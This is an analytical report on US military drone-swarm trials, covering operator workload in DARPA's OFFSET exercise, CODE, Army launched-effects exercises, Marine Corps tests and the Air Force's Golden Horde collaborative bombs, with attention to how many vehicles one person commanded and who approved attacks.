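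On another occasion, the team kept issuing orders even though the vehicle positions in the headset were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. At an illustrative speed of 5 metres per second, a drone covers 150 metres in half a minute, about half the width of the town, so its icon could have been over the wrong building.

CCAST's automatic selection also had a flaw. The team added simulated vehicles that appeared to the commander alongside the real ones, and the dispatcher treated both kinds alike. When the team wanted to use only simulated vehicles, the commander had to pick them by hand, and a mistake could have launched a real drone close to the safety crew.

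The scenario neutralised many CCAST vehicles before they got far into the town. To keep the mission going, a person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and revived the aircraft that had returned. Many of those aircraft would have been lost in a real battle, so the long sessions are weak evidence of how long a swarm would survive.

In the final session, one of CCAST's commanders ordered five drones to attack a fortified target that took several vehicles to neutralise, but only one drone took off.

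## How hard the OFFSET commanders worked

When four out of five drones fail to take off, the commander has to find out why, pick other drones and give the order again. Adams and colleagues measured how much this kind of work strained the CCAST commanders at Fort Campbell, using data from twelve shifts in which two commanders took turns wearing sensors. The commanders were overloaded in 3.1 percent of the workload estimates, meaning their workload had reached a level at which people tend to perform worse.

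Adams and colleagues found that overload was usually brief. They conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots, but they reach that figure only by counting simulated vehicles.

### How the team measured workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded the voice. A meter on the table measured noise. Software turned these readings into a score in three steps:

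1. It took 30 seconds of readings and calculated how each one was changing.
2. Neural networks used these results to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. A fifth part, visual workload, came from a computer model.
3. The software gave the five parts equal weight and combined them into a score from 0 to 100.

It produced a new workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload, meaning the commander had too little to do. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of workload, as well as stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7.

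Both commanders had helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and used the virtual reality interface for three to eight hours a week, so, as with RISE, the results don't show how a newly trained soldier would cope. But conditions were much harder than in a laboratory. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, and the command room was often so cold that the commanders kept the hand controllers inside their clothes before a shift.

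### What the average hides

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range and none were in the underload range. At five seconds per score, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.19 percent, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal scores instead of the total.

The share varied widely between shifts. The vehicle numbers below are what the team planned to use, according to the briefings before each shift. "Then" marks a change during the shift.

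| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Physical vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 1 | 0 | 17, then 93 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 93, then 0 | 118, then 80 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
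| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118, then 0, then 81 | 0, then 30, then 125, then 30 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 1 (2 also commanding, not measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not reliably increase with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came on a rainy day in a hotel conference room, with 26 simulated vehicles. One of the lowest came on 14 November, when the team planned to use about 90 physical vehicles and more than 100 virtual ones.

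Commander 2 was overloaded in 4.8 percent of workload scores and Commander 1 in 1.7 percent. Commander 2 had the two hardest outdoor shifts, so the difference doesn't show that Commander 1 was better at the job.

### Thirty-five minutes in front of visitors

During one of those shifts, on 16 November, DARPA's guests watched from 10:00 until about 10:35. The team wanted to send out every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. While the guests watched, 70 of 432 scores, or 16.2 percent, were in the overload range. After they left, the share fell to 4.7 percent.

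The audience made the work harder. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but Commander 2 began giving new orders early to get the swarm moving. The day's highest score, 70.23, came at 10:07, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been neutralised.

The longest overload that day came after the guests had left. It began at 10:43 and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out which vehicles were still active and which aircraft needed new batteries.

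Commander 2 had an even longer spell of 4 minutes and 15 seconds the next day. The LTE network was failing, and the team had switched to 30 virtual vehicles. The commander was creating orders and trying to send them while the system kept malfunctioning. Malfunctions could therefore make 30 vehicles more work to command than 90 that responded properly.

### Why orders were harder than vehicles

Starting a prepared mission plan added almost no work. In the Oregon State University podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams explains that the commander only had to press a button. Workload rose while a commander prepared a new tactic and fell once the order went out.

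Giving orders to groups of vehicles saved work, as it had at the Naval Postgraduate School. Shortly before 10:35 on 16 November, Commander 2 issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty vehicles. Later that morning, the commander gave a series of orders, each to between one and four ground vehicles, and some of the workload scores reached overload.

The advantage disappeared when the commanders couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles. One reason for the distrust was that the dispatcher didn't distinguish real drones from simulated ones. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when picking vehicles by hand for one order after another.

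Precise positioning was also difficult. Commander 1 described placing a waypoint within two feet of a target's suspected location while allowing for GPS errors and guessing how the route planner would behave.

Both commanders said talking to people outside the headset added to their work. One mentioned a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. Counting only the person at the controls would miss this extra work, because the colleague choosing tasks also takes up the commander's attention.

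In the last session, the two commanders each took half of CCAST's area. Commander 1 felt that the split reduced the workload, but Commander 2 felt that it added work. Commander 2 had to run the mission plan, warn Commander 1 about possible conflicts and work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. Only Commander 1 wore working sensors, so the zero in the table doesn't include Commander 2's workload.

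### How reliable the scores are

The team couldn't measure visual workload, which Commander 1 considered the largest part of the job, because the headset had no eye tracker and left no room for a separate one. It instead used a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. That average couldn't rise when the display became crowded, so it may have hidden some overload.

The noise meter failed in every shift. In the five shifts with any good readings, only 21.9 percent of the readings were usable. The team filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. This affected the estimates of both auditory and cognitive workload, because the software used noise for both. Speech data were entirely or almost entirely missing for six of the twelve shifts, including the hotel shift with the highest share of overload.

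Stress may have pushed other scores too high. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it can raise heart and breathing rates, which the software may wrongly count as physical effort. That error could noticeably raise the overall score. Between 10:43 and 11:01 on 16 November, the physical estimate dropped from 63 to 12 and the overall score fell from 61 to 51, while the cognitive, speech and auditory estimates barely changed, going from 56, 58 and 51 to 58, 56 and 49.

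The physical estimate therefore raised the score from normal to overload. Commander 2 wasn't moving enough to justify a physical estimate of 63, so at least part of the day's longest overload was probably stress or fatigue. The commander's own overall rating at 10:43, converted to a 100-point scale, was only 39.

The threshold of 60 is another weakness. It came from earlier work on supervising a single simulated aircraft, and nobody had tested whether a swarm commander's performance would also drop at that point. Lowering it to 55 would have put roughly half the scores from the visitors' 35 minutes in overload, since the average score in that period was 54.85.

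Adams and colleagues reply that their method had worked in several laboratory studies and that the scores at Fort Campbell rose when the commanders had more to do. They also argue that filling in a missing part with a model's average gives a better estimate than leaving the part out. These are good reasons to trust the timing of the peaks, but weaker support for a precise share of 3.1 percent.

### Did one person command 100 robots?

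Adams and colleagues ask in their title whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots, and they answer "Yes!" Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely". The university also announced that one person could do this without "an undue workload".

On 16 November, Commander 2 sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, some of them more than once. The team then added 30 virtual vehicles, and the number of different vehicles deployed reached 103. Only 91 physical vehicles were available, so at least 12 of the 103 were virtual. The 103 may not all have been active at the same time, because the number of active vehicles fell sharply whenever the scenario neutralised a large group.

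Virtual vehicles were also easier to command. They always started their tasks and never blocked one another, so the commander had less of the work that had caused the peaks. On 17 November, Commander 2 had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all of them virtual.

In the last session, the team set out 140 physical vehicles and deployed 110 different vehicles, but it had two commanders and added 50 virtual vehicles partway through.

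The paper's vehicle counts are also inconsistent. For 14 November, it lists 8 ground vehicles and 78 aircraft but gives a total of 93 instead of 86. The main text mentions up to 139 physical aircraft and 44 ground vehicles in the final exercise, while the largest numbers in the appendix are 110 and 30. Some of these differences may come from mixing counts of planned, available and deployed vehicles.

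The counts in the paper show that one person could send out more than 70 physical vehicles within about half an hour and could command more than 100 simulated ones at once. Adams told the university podcast that the team had deployed over a hundred vehicles "simultaneously", but the counts don't show this for physical vehicles under one commander.

One person may still be able to command 100 physical robots. Taranta and colleagues reported that one user commanded 174 at the same exercise, mostly on scouting tasks. But the CCAST workload scores don't measure how hard that user worked, because RISE had a different interface and divided the work differently.

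Adams's main defence is that the overload never lasted long. She said the commanders told her they never felt unable to continue. That is compatible with Commander 1 feeling "red lined", since a person can be at the limit and still carry on. She also called the work a first step and not "a final solution". *GURU* (2026), a paper that includes software for supervising teams of aircraft, also gives the figure of 100 robots but adds that the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

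Even a short overload could matter in combat. CCAST's aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so an overload of 3 minutes and 35 seconds would last about a fifth to a third of a flight.

### Later experiments on swarm size

Recent laboratory experiments suggest that the number of drones matters more when a person has to follow each one. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated building inspections. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a model of the area, similar to CCAST's. They could reroute each drone or fly it by hand. The researchers paused the simulation to quiz the pilots about the drones.

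| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness occurred as the number of drones rose from five to ten. With 15, pilots relied more on the automation and concentrated on problems. One pilot said keeping a large fleet safe left little capacity to improve the plan.

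The drop in points per drone is weaker evidence that the pilots were struggling. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points, so the drones may have been running out of places to inspect. There were only six pilots, so the other differences are also uncertain.

These results don't contradict CCAST's, because its commanders could give orders to groups and didn't have to follow each drone. Two of Xu and colleagues' pilots asked for a way to control drones in groups. But the fall in awareness suggests that workload alone may not be enough to judge CCAST, whose commanders were never asked similar questions about what their vehicles were doing.

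Changes in the size of a swarm can also affect workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. After a small decrease in swarm size, they tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the size had stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower.

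Larger changes removed this pattern, and large increases made the answers less accurate. CCAST's swarm changed size constantly as vehicles launched, ran low on power or were neutralised, so a fixed number of vehicles may be a poor guide to a commander's workload. But the experiment can't explain the peaks at Fort Campbell, because its participants only watched. Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

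The method of control can also affect workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants reported an average workload of 11.87 on a 21-point scale with teleoperation and 9.66 with an interface based on shepherding. How closely the swarm held together made no significant difference. This fits the evidence from Fort Campbell that the kind of orders a person gives can matter more than the number of vehicles.

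### Workload and target decisions

Nobody scored how well the commanders chose targets at Fort Campbell, and a commander's workload doesn't show whether they sent vehicles to the right building. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but don't compare the number of mistakes during overload with the number at other times. On 16 November, the goal for the first half-hour was to keep vehicles moving, and meeting that goal would show little about whether they were going after the right targets.

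The low average may also partly reflect the fact that commanders didn't have to approve each simulated attack. If, in a hypothetical case, the swarm found 12 hostiles in five minutes and the commander needed 20 seconds to check each one, the checks would take four minutes, leaving one for blocked vehicles, new orders and questions from colleagues.

A commander who had to confirm real targets by eye would also need pictures from the vehicles. Adams and colleagues expect even a few live video feeds to increase the workload.

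## Air-launched drones and infantry swarms in Army and Marine Corps trials

A commander can confirm targets by eye only while the radio link works. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tested whether a team of aircraft could continue its missions after a simulated loss of radio contact and satellite navigation. These tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in 2018 and 2019.

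### What CODE's commander decided in advance

DARPA wanted one person to supervise a team of aircraft. Its programme summary, *CODE*, describes aircraft that recommend what the team should do next and a supervisor who approves or rejects each recommendation. The aircraft would find targets and engage them "under established rules of engagement".

DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) gives an example of an order. The commander circles some of the aircraft on a screen and says, "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says, "Group 1 search this area." The software divides the search among the circled aircraft and gives their old tasks to the rest of the team. Depending on rules set before the mission, it then either carries out the plan at once or waits for the commander's approval.

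Those rules matter most when the link fails. An aircraft that needs approval will wait until contact returns. For the team to continue without its commander, someone must authorize it in advance to change its plan, and perhaps to attack.

### Six real aircraft at Yuma

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in 2018 in which up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives. They then worked together to navigate, search for targets and engage them, despite simulated air defences and the loss of radio and GPS. Planners had entered some targets beforehand, and others appeared during the mission.

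The final demonstration, in February 2019, consisted of four runs with six real RQ-23 Tigershark propeller drones and a disputed number of virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) lists up to 14, but *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success*, from Johns Hopkins APL, which built the simulation, lists 24. APL may have repeated the 2018 figure. DARPA said that a Tigershark had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the agency wanted to equip.

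Earlier drones that lost contact went back to their last programmed mission. CODE aircraft could instead share information and change their plan together when a new target or threat appeared. An Air Force adviser said CODE used "play-based tactics", so programmers had written the available behaviours beforehand, as with Perdix.

### How to lose GPS without losing the aircraft

Jamming the real GPS signal would have endangered the aircraft, so the organisers simulated it. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, explain how this worked in CODE's earlier tests at China Lake. The Yuma flights used the same simulation network:

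1. A computer on the ground tracks how far each aircraft is from an imaginary jammer.
2. If an aircraft gets too close, simulation software on board deletes incoming messages before the CODE software can read them.
3. To imitate the loss of GPS, the simulation gives CODE a false position, and the error grows as the flight goes on.
4. The autopilot still receives the true position. The simulation shifts CODE's orders to the autopilot so that the aircraft goes where a lost aircraft would have gone.

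Suppose CODE's estimate of the aircraft's position is 200 metres too far east, and the aircraft is meant to fly one kilometre north. CODE orders the autopilot to a point one kilometre north of the estimated position. Because the autopilot has true GPS, it would fly to exactly that point and cancel out the error. The simulation therefore moves the point 200 metres west, so the aircraft flies due north and stays 200 metres west of its estimated position.

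The ground pilots kept a real control link to each aircraft. At China Lake, an onboard switch disconnected the CODE software if that link failed for longer than a set time. Another computer blocked dangerous orders, such as one to terminate the aircraft.

These were sensible precautions, and the method is a fair test of the planning software. But it doesn't show whether the radios linking the aircraft would keep working against a real jammer.

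The tests also needed far more people than one mission commander. Scheidt and colleagues list a test conductor, someone to run the simulation, operators for the CODE software, and an aircraft crew of a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander.

### Who approved CODE's attacks

DARPA wrote in 2018 that when aircraft lost contact, they pursued their objectives "without live human direction". If a target appeared while the whole team was out of contact, nobody could have approved an attack on that particular target. The mission commander could influence the choice only beforehand, through the objectives and rules.

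CODE therefore came closer than Perdix or the Navy's patrol boats to a swarm that selects and attacks a target by itself, though only in simulation. DARPA's announcements don't give the rules that applied at Yuma, or how many targets the team attacked correctly and how many by mistake.

Recognising targets was probably easy in the Yuma flights, because the engineers had planned to add simulated targets to the aircraft's data after the stage where recognition software examines the camera images. An aircraft would then receive a ready-made detection and wouldn't have to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. OFFSET's printed tags simplified recognition in much the same way.

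DARPA handed CODE to Naval Air Systems Command in 2019, and the Navy offered to share the software with the other services.

### Six scouts at Project Convergence

The Army wanted small drones to look ahead for helicopter crews and find targets for artillery. It calls these drones launched effects, formerly air-launched effects. Aircraft or vehicles release them to scout, jam, act as decoys or strike. Most of these trials used the ALTIUS 600, which weighs 20 to 27 pounds and can fly for at least four hours, according to The War Zone's *28-Drone Swarm Just Led The Way For A Simulated Air Assault Mission* (2022).

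In August and September 2020, the Army tested 34 technologies at Yuma in an experiment called Project Convergence. *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming* (Roque, 2020) reports that the Army launched six ALTIUS drones from Black Hawk helicopters, a ground rail and the back of a truck. *Flooding the zone* (SD Québec, 2020), a repost of a Defense News article, lists four air launches and two truck launches. After the main demonstration, the Army released two more ALTIUS drones from a Gray Eagle, a much larger drone.

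The small drones looked for targets and relayed radio messages, which extended the network to 61.9 kilometres. None of these accounts gives the number of operators.

The drones relayed data to one another, but the accounts don't describe them dividing up a search or taking over one another's work. On this evidence, they scouted in parallel, with little or no collective autonomy.

### From a drone's report to a howitzer

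One of the Yuma engagements began with the small drones and ended with a howitzer shot. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* (2020) and Fox News describe most of the steps, and the Army's general rules supply the fourth:

1. A Black Hawk, standing in for a future scout helicopter, used a small drone to find enemy rocket launchers.
2. The report travelled back over the radio network.
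3. A program called Firestorm added the target to a shared map and recommended a weapon, in this case a long-range howitzer.
4. A person confirmed that the target was hostile and approved the shot.
5. The howitzer fired a guided shell and hit a rocket launcher about 56 kilometres away.

Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the experiment, said that a human had to confirm that detected forces were "enemy or a threat" before anyone fired (Breaking Defense, *A Slew To A Kill*, 2020). For a different shot, in which a satellite found the target, operators approved Firestorm's choice of howitzer, according to C4ISRNET (2020), and a commander made the final decision to strike, according to Stars and Stripes (2020). Aviation Week doesn't say who approved the shot that the drones had set up.

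Before anyone approved a shot, Firestorm ranked the targets, compared the available weapons and made sure that two weapons didn't fire at the same target by accident. The U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (2020) says the program both recommends weapons and "tasks" them. According to C4ISRNET, operators could approve a recommendation with a few mouse clicks, and the orders then went out.

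Firestorm could turn a vehicle's machine gun towards the enemy, but a gunner looked through the sights and pulled the trigger. With a howitzer, neither the person approving the shot nor the crew can see the target directly, so checking it depends on images from elsewhere. C4ISRNET reports that users could open images and live video on the shared map and that operators sent a drone to confirm the threat in some engagements.

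Army officials said the new system cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The human check has to fit into those 20 seconds. If the software and the network took 12, for example, the person would have eight seconds to look at a picture, decide whether it showed an enemy and approve the weapon.

That is a short time to catch an error, and the software made errors. Coffman called its target recognition "brittle" and said it needed more training, especially for use while moving over rough ground. In another engagement, one Gray Eagle sent target data to a second, which released a guided munition, but the communication link failed and the munition missed.

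### One lieutenant and one drone at EDGE 21

In May 2021, small drones scouted for three Black Hawks carrying soldiers to a landing zone during the Army's EDGE 21 exercise at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Army Times (2021) reports that three ALTIUS drones flew in the final scenario, one launched from a C-12 transport aircraft and two from an all-terrain vehicle. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Shows Off Future Warfare At The EDGE* (2021) also mentions ALTIUS drones from a Gray Eagle and one of the helicopters, so the total may have been higher.

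The drones' reports went to the task force commander, who identified a possible threat to the north. He discussed it with the crews in flight and changed his plan. In earlier air assaults, soldiers received their last update before boarding and might then fly for up to an hour without another.

After landing, First Lieutenant Frankie Whalen of the 82nd Airborne Division took control of one drone with a tablet. He flew it over ground his squad couldn't see and turned its camera to look for an ambush. Engineers had programmed the drone to keep clear of crewed aircraft, but Whalen chose where it flew and where its camera pointed. Army Times reports that he learned the controls in under an hour. Whalen told Aviation Week that the tablet "could be more user-friendly".

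U.S. Army (2021) adds that platoon leaders could direct the routes of several drones, so a person was still steering individual aircraft rather than leaving the group to divide the work. The drones also carried software to help recognise targets, but the published accounts don't describe them coordinating beyond sharing data.

People kept closer control over the weapons. The Army had three loitering munitions with a "man in the loop", and two of them destroyed a radar and a control station. It held back the third because of timing, not doubts about the target. Army Times reports that the third would not have struck at the same time as the others, so the Army aborted the attack to save an expensive weapon. Aviation Week says that a timing problem prevented the launch.

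The two outlets also disagree about which drone refined the target's location. Army Times credits a large, fast drone launched from a Gray Eagle. Aviation Week says that this drone only relayed radio messages and that ALTIUS drones refined the location. Aviation Week is probably right, because Army Times also reports that the large drone carried communications equipment at Dugway and would get a radar afterwards.

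### The 28-drone swarm at EDGE 22

A year later, at EDGE 22, the Army announced a swarm of 28 drones under one operator. They flew in four waves of seven, and the Army's own account, *Interoperability key to successful EDGE22, future conflicts* (Tolson, 2022), describes the exercise as "maxing out at seven in one swarm". The waves may have overlapped, since an ALTIUS can fly for hours, but the evidence better supports one person commanding seven coordinated drones than 28.

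Each wave had its own role:

1. The drones in the first wave scouted and reported threats.
2. The second wave helped to overwhelm the enemy's defences.
3. The third attacked targets or found them for long-range weapons.
4. The fourth checked the damage.

The attacks were simulated. The War Zone reports that all 28 drones were ALTIUS 600s, each carrying reconnaissance equipment. Before the exercise, The War Zone's *Army To Test Its Biggest Interactive Drone Swarm Ever Over Utah* (2022) reported that the Army planned to mix ALTIUS drones with Coyotes, the drones from the Navy's LOCUST trials.

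Major General Walter Rugen, who led the Army's work on future helicopters, compared the group to a wolf pack. In remarks that The Watch took from Defense News, he said that an "alpha" runs the pack, each wolf has a duty, and another wolf takes over if one "gets knocked out". In Scharre's terms this is a hierarchy, with a rule for replacing losses, and it goes well beyond the parallel scouting of 2020 and 2021.

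But Rugen was speaking before the exercise, so he was describing how the system was designed to work. Neither Tolson nor The War Zone reports a drone dropping out and another taking its place. An Army spokesperson said the team had to overcome unspecified "challenges" before it could "eventually" fly a wave of seven.

The reduction in operators was more concrete. The Army's aviation research centre said the same operations would have needed three or four people a year earlier. For a wave of seven, that is about two drones per person. As in other trials, the count of one operator excludes the soldiers who launched the drones.

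Rugen had also expected to fly "the largest interactive drone swarm ever". The Perdix swarm had included 103 drones in 2016, so the claim holds only in the narrower form Tolson gives, that Rugen's was the largest swarm of air-launched effects.

| Trial | Small drones | Launched from | Roles | People in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | 6, then 2 more | Black Hawks, ground rail, truck; later a Gray Eagle | Scouting, finding targets, relaying messages | Number not published |
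| EDGE 21, 2021 | At least 3 | C-12 aircraft, all-terrain vehicle | Scouting a landing zone | One lieutenant took over one drone; total not published |
| EDGE 22, 2022 | 28, in waves of 7 | Aircraft and ground vehicles | Scouting, overwhelming defences, simulated attack, checking damage | One operator |

It is unclear from the published accounts of EDGE 22 who approved the simulated attacks. The operator may have approved each one, or may only have started the third wave and let the drones pick their targets. Letting the drones pick targets would be a much bigger step than reducing the crew from four people to one.

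### Forty drones against American troops

At the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, the Army uses drone swarms to play the enemy. Visiting brigades fight mock battles there against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, the resident opposing force. *Drone Incoming* (Newsome, 2019), an official photo caption, describes a swarm of 40 drones during a battle for the mock town of Razish on 8 May 2019 and calls it the first of many.

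A later swarm, also of 40 quadcopters, became much better known after Brigadier General Curtis Taylor, the centre's commander, posted a video of it in September 2022. The video showed the drones flying ahead of a dawn attack on troops from the 1st Armored Division. According to Task & Purpose, Taylor wrote that they carried cameras and the laser equipment that scores hits in training, and that they could carry lethal munitions. The War Zone said the video had "dystopian overtones".

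These drones may have had less collective autonomy than the seven at Dugway. Flying describes them as "networked on a singular flight path". If they only followed a shared route, they were more like a drone light show than Perdix. Neither Newsome's caption nor Taylor's post explains who controlled the drones or whether they adjusted to one another.

At first, it may not matter to the troops under attack whether the 40 aircraft coordinate, because the troops have to spot them and decide which to shoot at either way. It would matter once the troops began shooting them down, because a coordinating swarm could send other drones to fill the gaps.

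### Four drones instead of 42

Ordinary units have found it hard to get large numbers of drones into the air. In September 2025, part of the 82nd Airborne Division fought an eight-day mock battle at Fort Irwin. DroneXL (2026) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Mat Scott wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four.

A team of 11 drone operators and seven electronic warfare specialists was still able to use those four to identify targets for 44 percent of the 2,692 mortar rounds fired in the exercise. The team found the targets and mortar crews attacked them, so someone could object at several points.

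The team had nearly three operators for each drone in the air, compared with one for every seven at EDGE 22. Some were probably resting or preparing other aircraft, since the battle lasted eight days. An exercise that runs day and night tests staffing harder than a single demonstration does.

The Army has also been giving launched effects to regular soldiers. In August 2025, artillery, infantry and aviation soldiers tested short-range models at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, according to the U.S. Army's *Advancing Army Innovation*. A photo from the trial shows soldiers setting up an ALTIUS 600.

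By June 2026, a launched effects platoon was using Switchblade 600s, drones that destroy themselves when they attack, in a mock battle at Fort Irwin. First Lieutenant William Kaiser told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the weapon could feel like "a God-gun". His platoon had destroyed 60 enemy vehicles in the first two days.

Sixty simulated kills suggest the drones were very useful to the platoon, but they don't show that the drones coordinated. A platoon could reach that number by launching one drone after another, with a soldier selecting a vehicle for each. The number also doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded against real armour and jamming.

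The Army's terms are also confusing. The caption from Lewis-McChord describes launched effects as distinct from loitering munitions, but the launched effects platoon at Fort Irwin was using one-way attack drones. The name of a unit or programme therefore doesn't show whether its drones scout or attack, let alone whether they work as a swarm.

### Marines with a tablet

Less has been published about the Marine Corps' swarm trials. One early project, Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), combined flying and ground robots to scout for an infantry squad. *Marine Corps Warfighting Lab tests autonomous reconnaissance* (Brady, 2016) describes an April 2016 test in a simulated town inside a hall at Quantico, Virginia.

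The robots used a program called the Distributed Real-time Autonomously Guided Operations Engine. The name suggests that they divided work among themselves, but it isn't evidence that they did. Brady calls the tests "conceptual" and presents UTACC as an example of what robots might do for a squad. Testing indoors also avoided wind, long distances and much of the radio trouble that OFFSET later had at Fort Campbell.

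In 2018, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said that one Marine had operated six drones at once. *Marines Test New Drone Swarms a Single Operator Can Control* (Harkins, 2018) reports that the goal was to control 15 drones from one handheld tablet and use them to jam enemy communications and attack targets.

Six drones is far fewer than the fifty aircraft that two people had commanded at Camp Roberts three years earlier, but those operators could give the screen their full attention, and a Marine on patrol can't. Captain Matt Cornachio, who worked on the project, wanted a "minimal operator burden" so that the Marine's face "isn't down in a tablet". For infantry, how often the operator has to look at the drones may limit a swarm's usefulness more than how many drones the software can handle.

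Cornachio described the idea as "having the machines do the work for you". That could mean drones dividing up a task or each following a preset route, so his remark doesn't establish that the six drones were a swarm.

The laboratory was also interested in loitering munitions. The Washington Times (2018) reports that the Marine Corps planned to give future drones automatic target recognition, partly so that one person could manage 15. The software would then do some of the searching, and the Marine would depend on its definition of a target. Flying six drones at once doesn't test how well this kind of target recognition would work.

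More recently, the Marine Corps has put much of its effort into drones that each need their own pilot. In January 2025 it set up an Attack Drone Team at Quantico to standardise tactics, according to the U.S. Department of War. It has also been buying one-way attack drones and first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from the onboard camera. The pilot normally chooses the target by flying the drone into it. This gives a person direct control over each attack, but fifteen drones in the air would need about fifteen pilots.

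GovCIO Media & Research's *Autonomous Drones Key to Marine Corps' Future Logistics* reports that the Marine Corps is developing autonomous aircraft for supply, reconnaissance and strike missions. The Department of War described the service's common command-and-control system for drones as still in development.

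## Bombs that share targets: the Golden Horde flight tests

Between December 2020 and May 2021, the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested twelve bombs that could exchange data on the way down and divide the targets among themselves. Weapons that adjust their targets or timing in this way are called collaborative munitions. An ordinary guided bomb receives its target before release and flies to it even if another bomb has already destroyed it.

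In June 2019, Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who ran the Air Force's weapons programmes, used the 2018 missile strikes on Syria to explain the idea. Each missile in those strikes had followed a preplanned route to a set target. If the first two missiles destroyed a target, he said, two more arriving four minutes later as insurance could go to "Target B" instead. *AFRL's New Goal*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force cut short Gray Wolf, a project to build new swarming cruise missiles, and moved the money to Golden Horde, which would network weapons the service already owned.

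### What went into the bomb

The Air Force Research Laboratory started with the Small Diameter Bomb, a 250-pound weapon that glides to its target. Trimble, in *Small Bombs, Jet-Powered Decoys To Demo Semi-Autonomy*, reports that the laboratory planned to take out the bomb's laser seeker and put new electronics in its place. They had three main parts:

- A radio, L3Harris's Banshee 2, let the bombs exchange data.
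- A seeker from Scientific Applications & Research Associates (SARA), the main contractor, detected GPS jammers.
- A processor from the Georgia Tech Research Institute held the playbook and the software that divided up the targets.

A jammer has to transmit to work, so a receiver can find it. But a seeker built to detect jammers probably can't find a parked truck or a silent radar. The bombs must have gotten the positions of any such targets from another source, most likely a list that planners loaded before the flight.

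### From release to impact

The laboratory's accounts of the tests give this sequence:

1. The bombs link up by radio.
2. They share what their seekers detect.
3. The software checks the possible targets against the preloaded rules of engagement. These are constraints that a mission planner loads into the weapon, not the legal and command rules given to forces.
4. It selects a play from the playbook.
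5. It assigns a target to each bomb.
6. The bombs time their arrival.

In Golden Horde, the software selected the play when conditions set by the planners were met, whereas in OFFSET a person usually selected it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Golden Horde Colosseum* fact sheet compares this to a football team that changes its play after seeing how the opponents have lined up. The preloaded rules had to specify what the bombs should do if they found no acceptable option.

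Useful plays were hard to write. In September 2020, three months before the first drop, the Air Force was still working out what the playbooks should contain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The assignment software isn't public, but an invented example shows what it has to do. Four bombs are gliding towards three targets. The planner has ranked a command post first, a radar second and a jammer third, and has specified two bombs for the command post. So the software assigns two bombs to the post, one to the radar and one to the jammer. If an air defence missile then destroys one of the bombs heading for the post, the software redirects the bomb assigned to the jammer, and the jammer survives because the planner ranked it last.

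The three remaining bombs can reach their targets in 80, 95 and 110 seconds. To strike together, they must all arrive at 110 seconds, so the first has to delay its arrival by 30 seconds and the second by 15, perhaps by flying a longer path. A glide bomb loses height as it flies, which limits how long it can wait and which new targets it can still reach.

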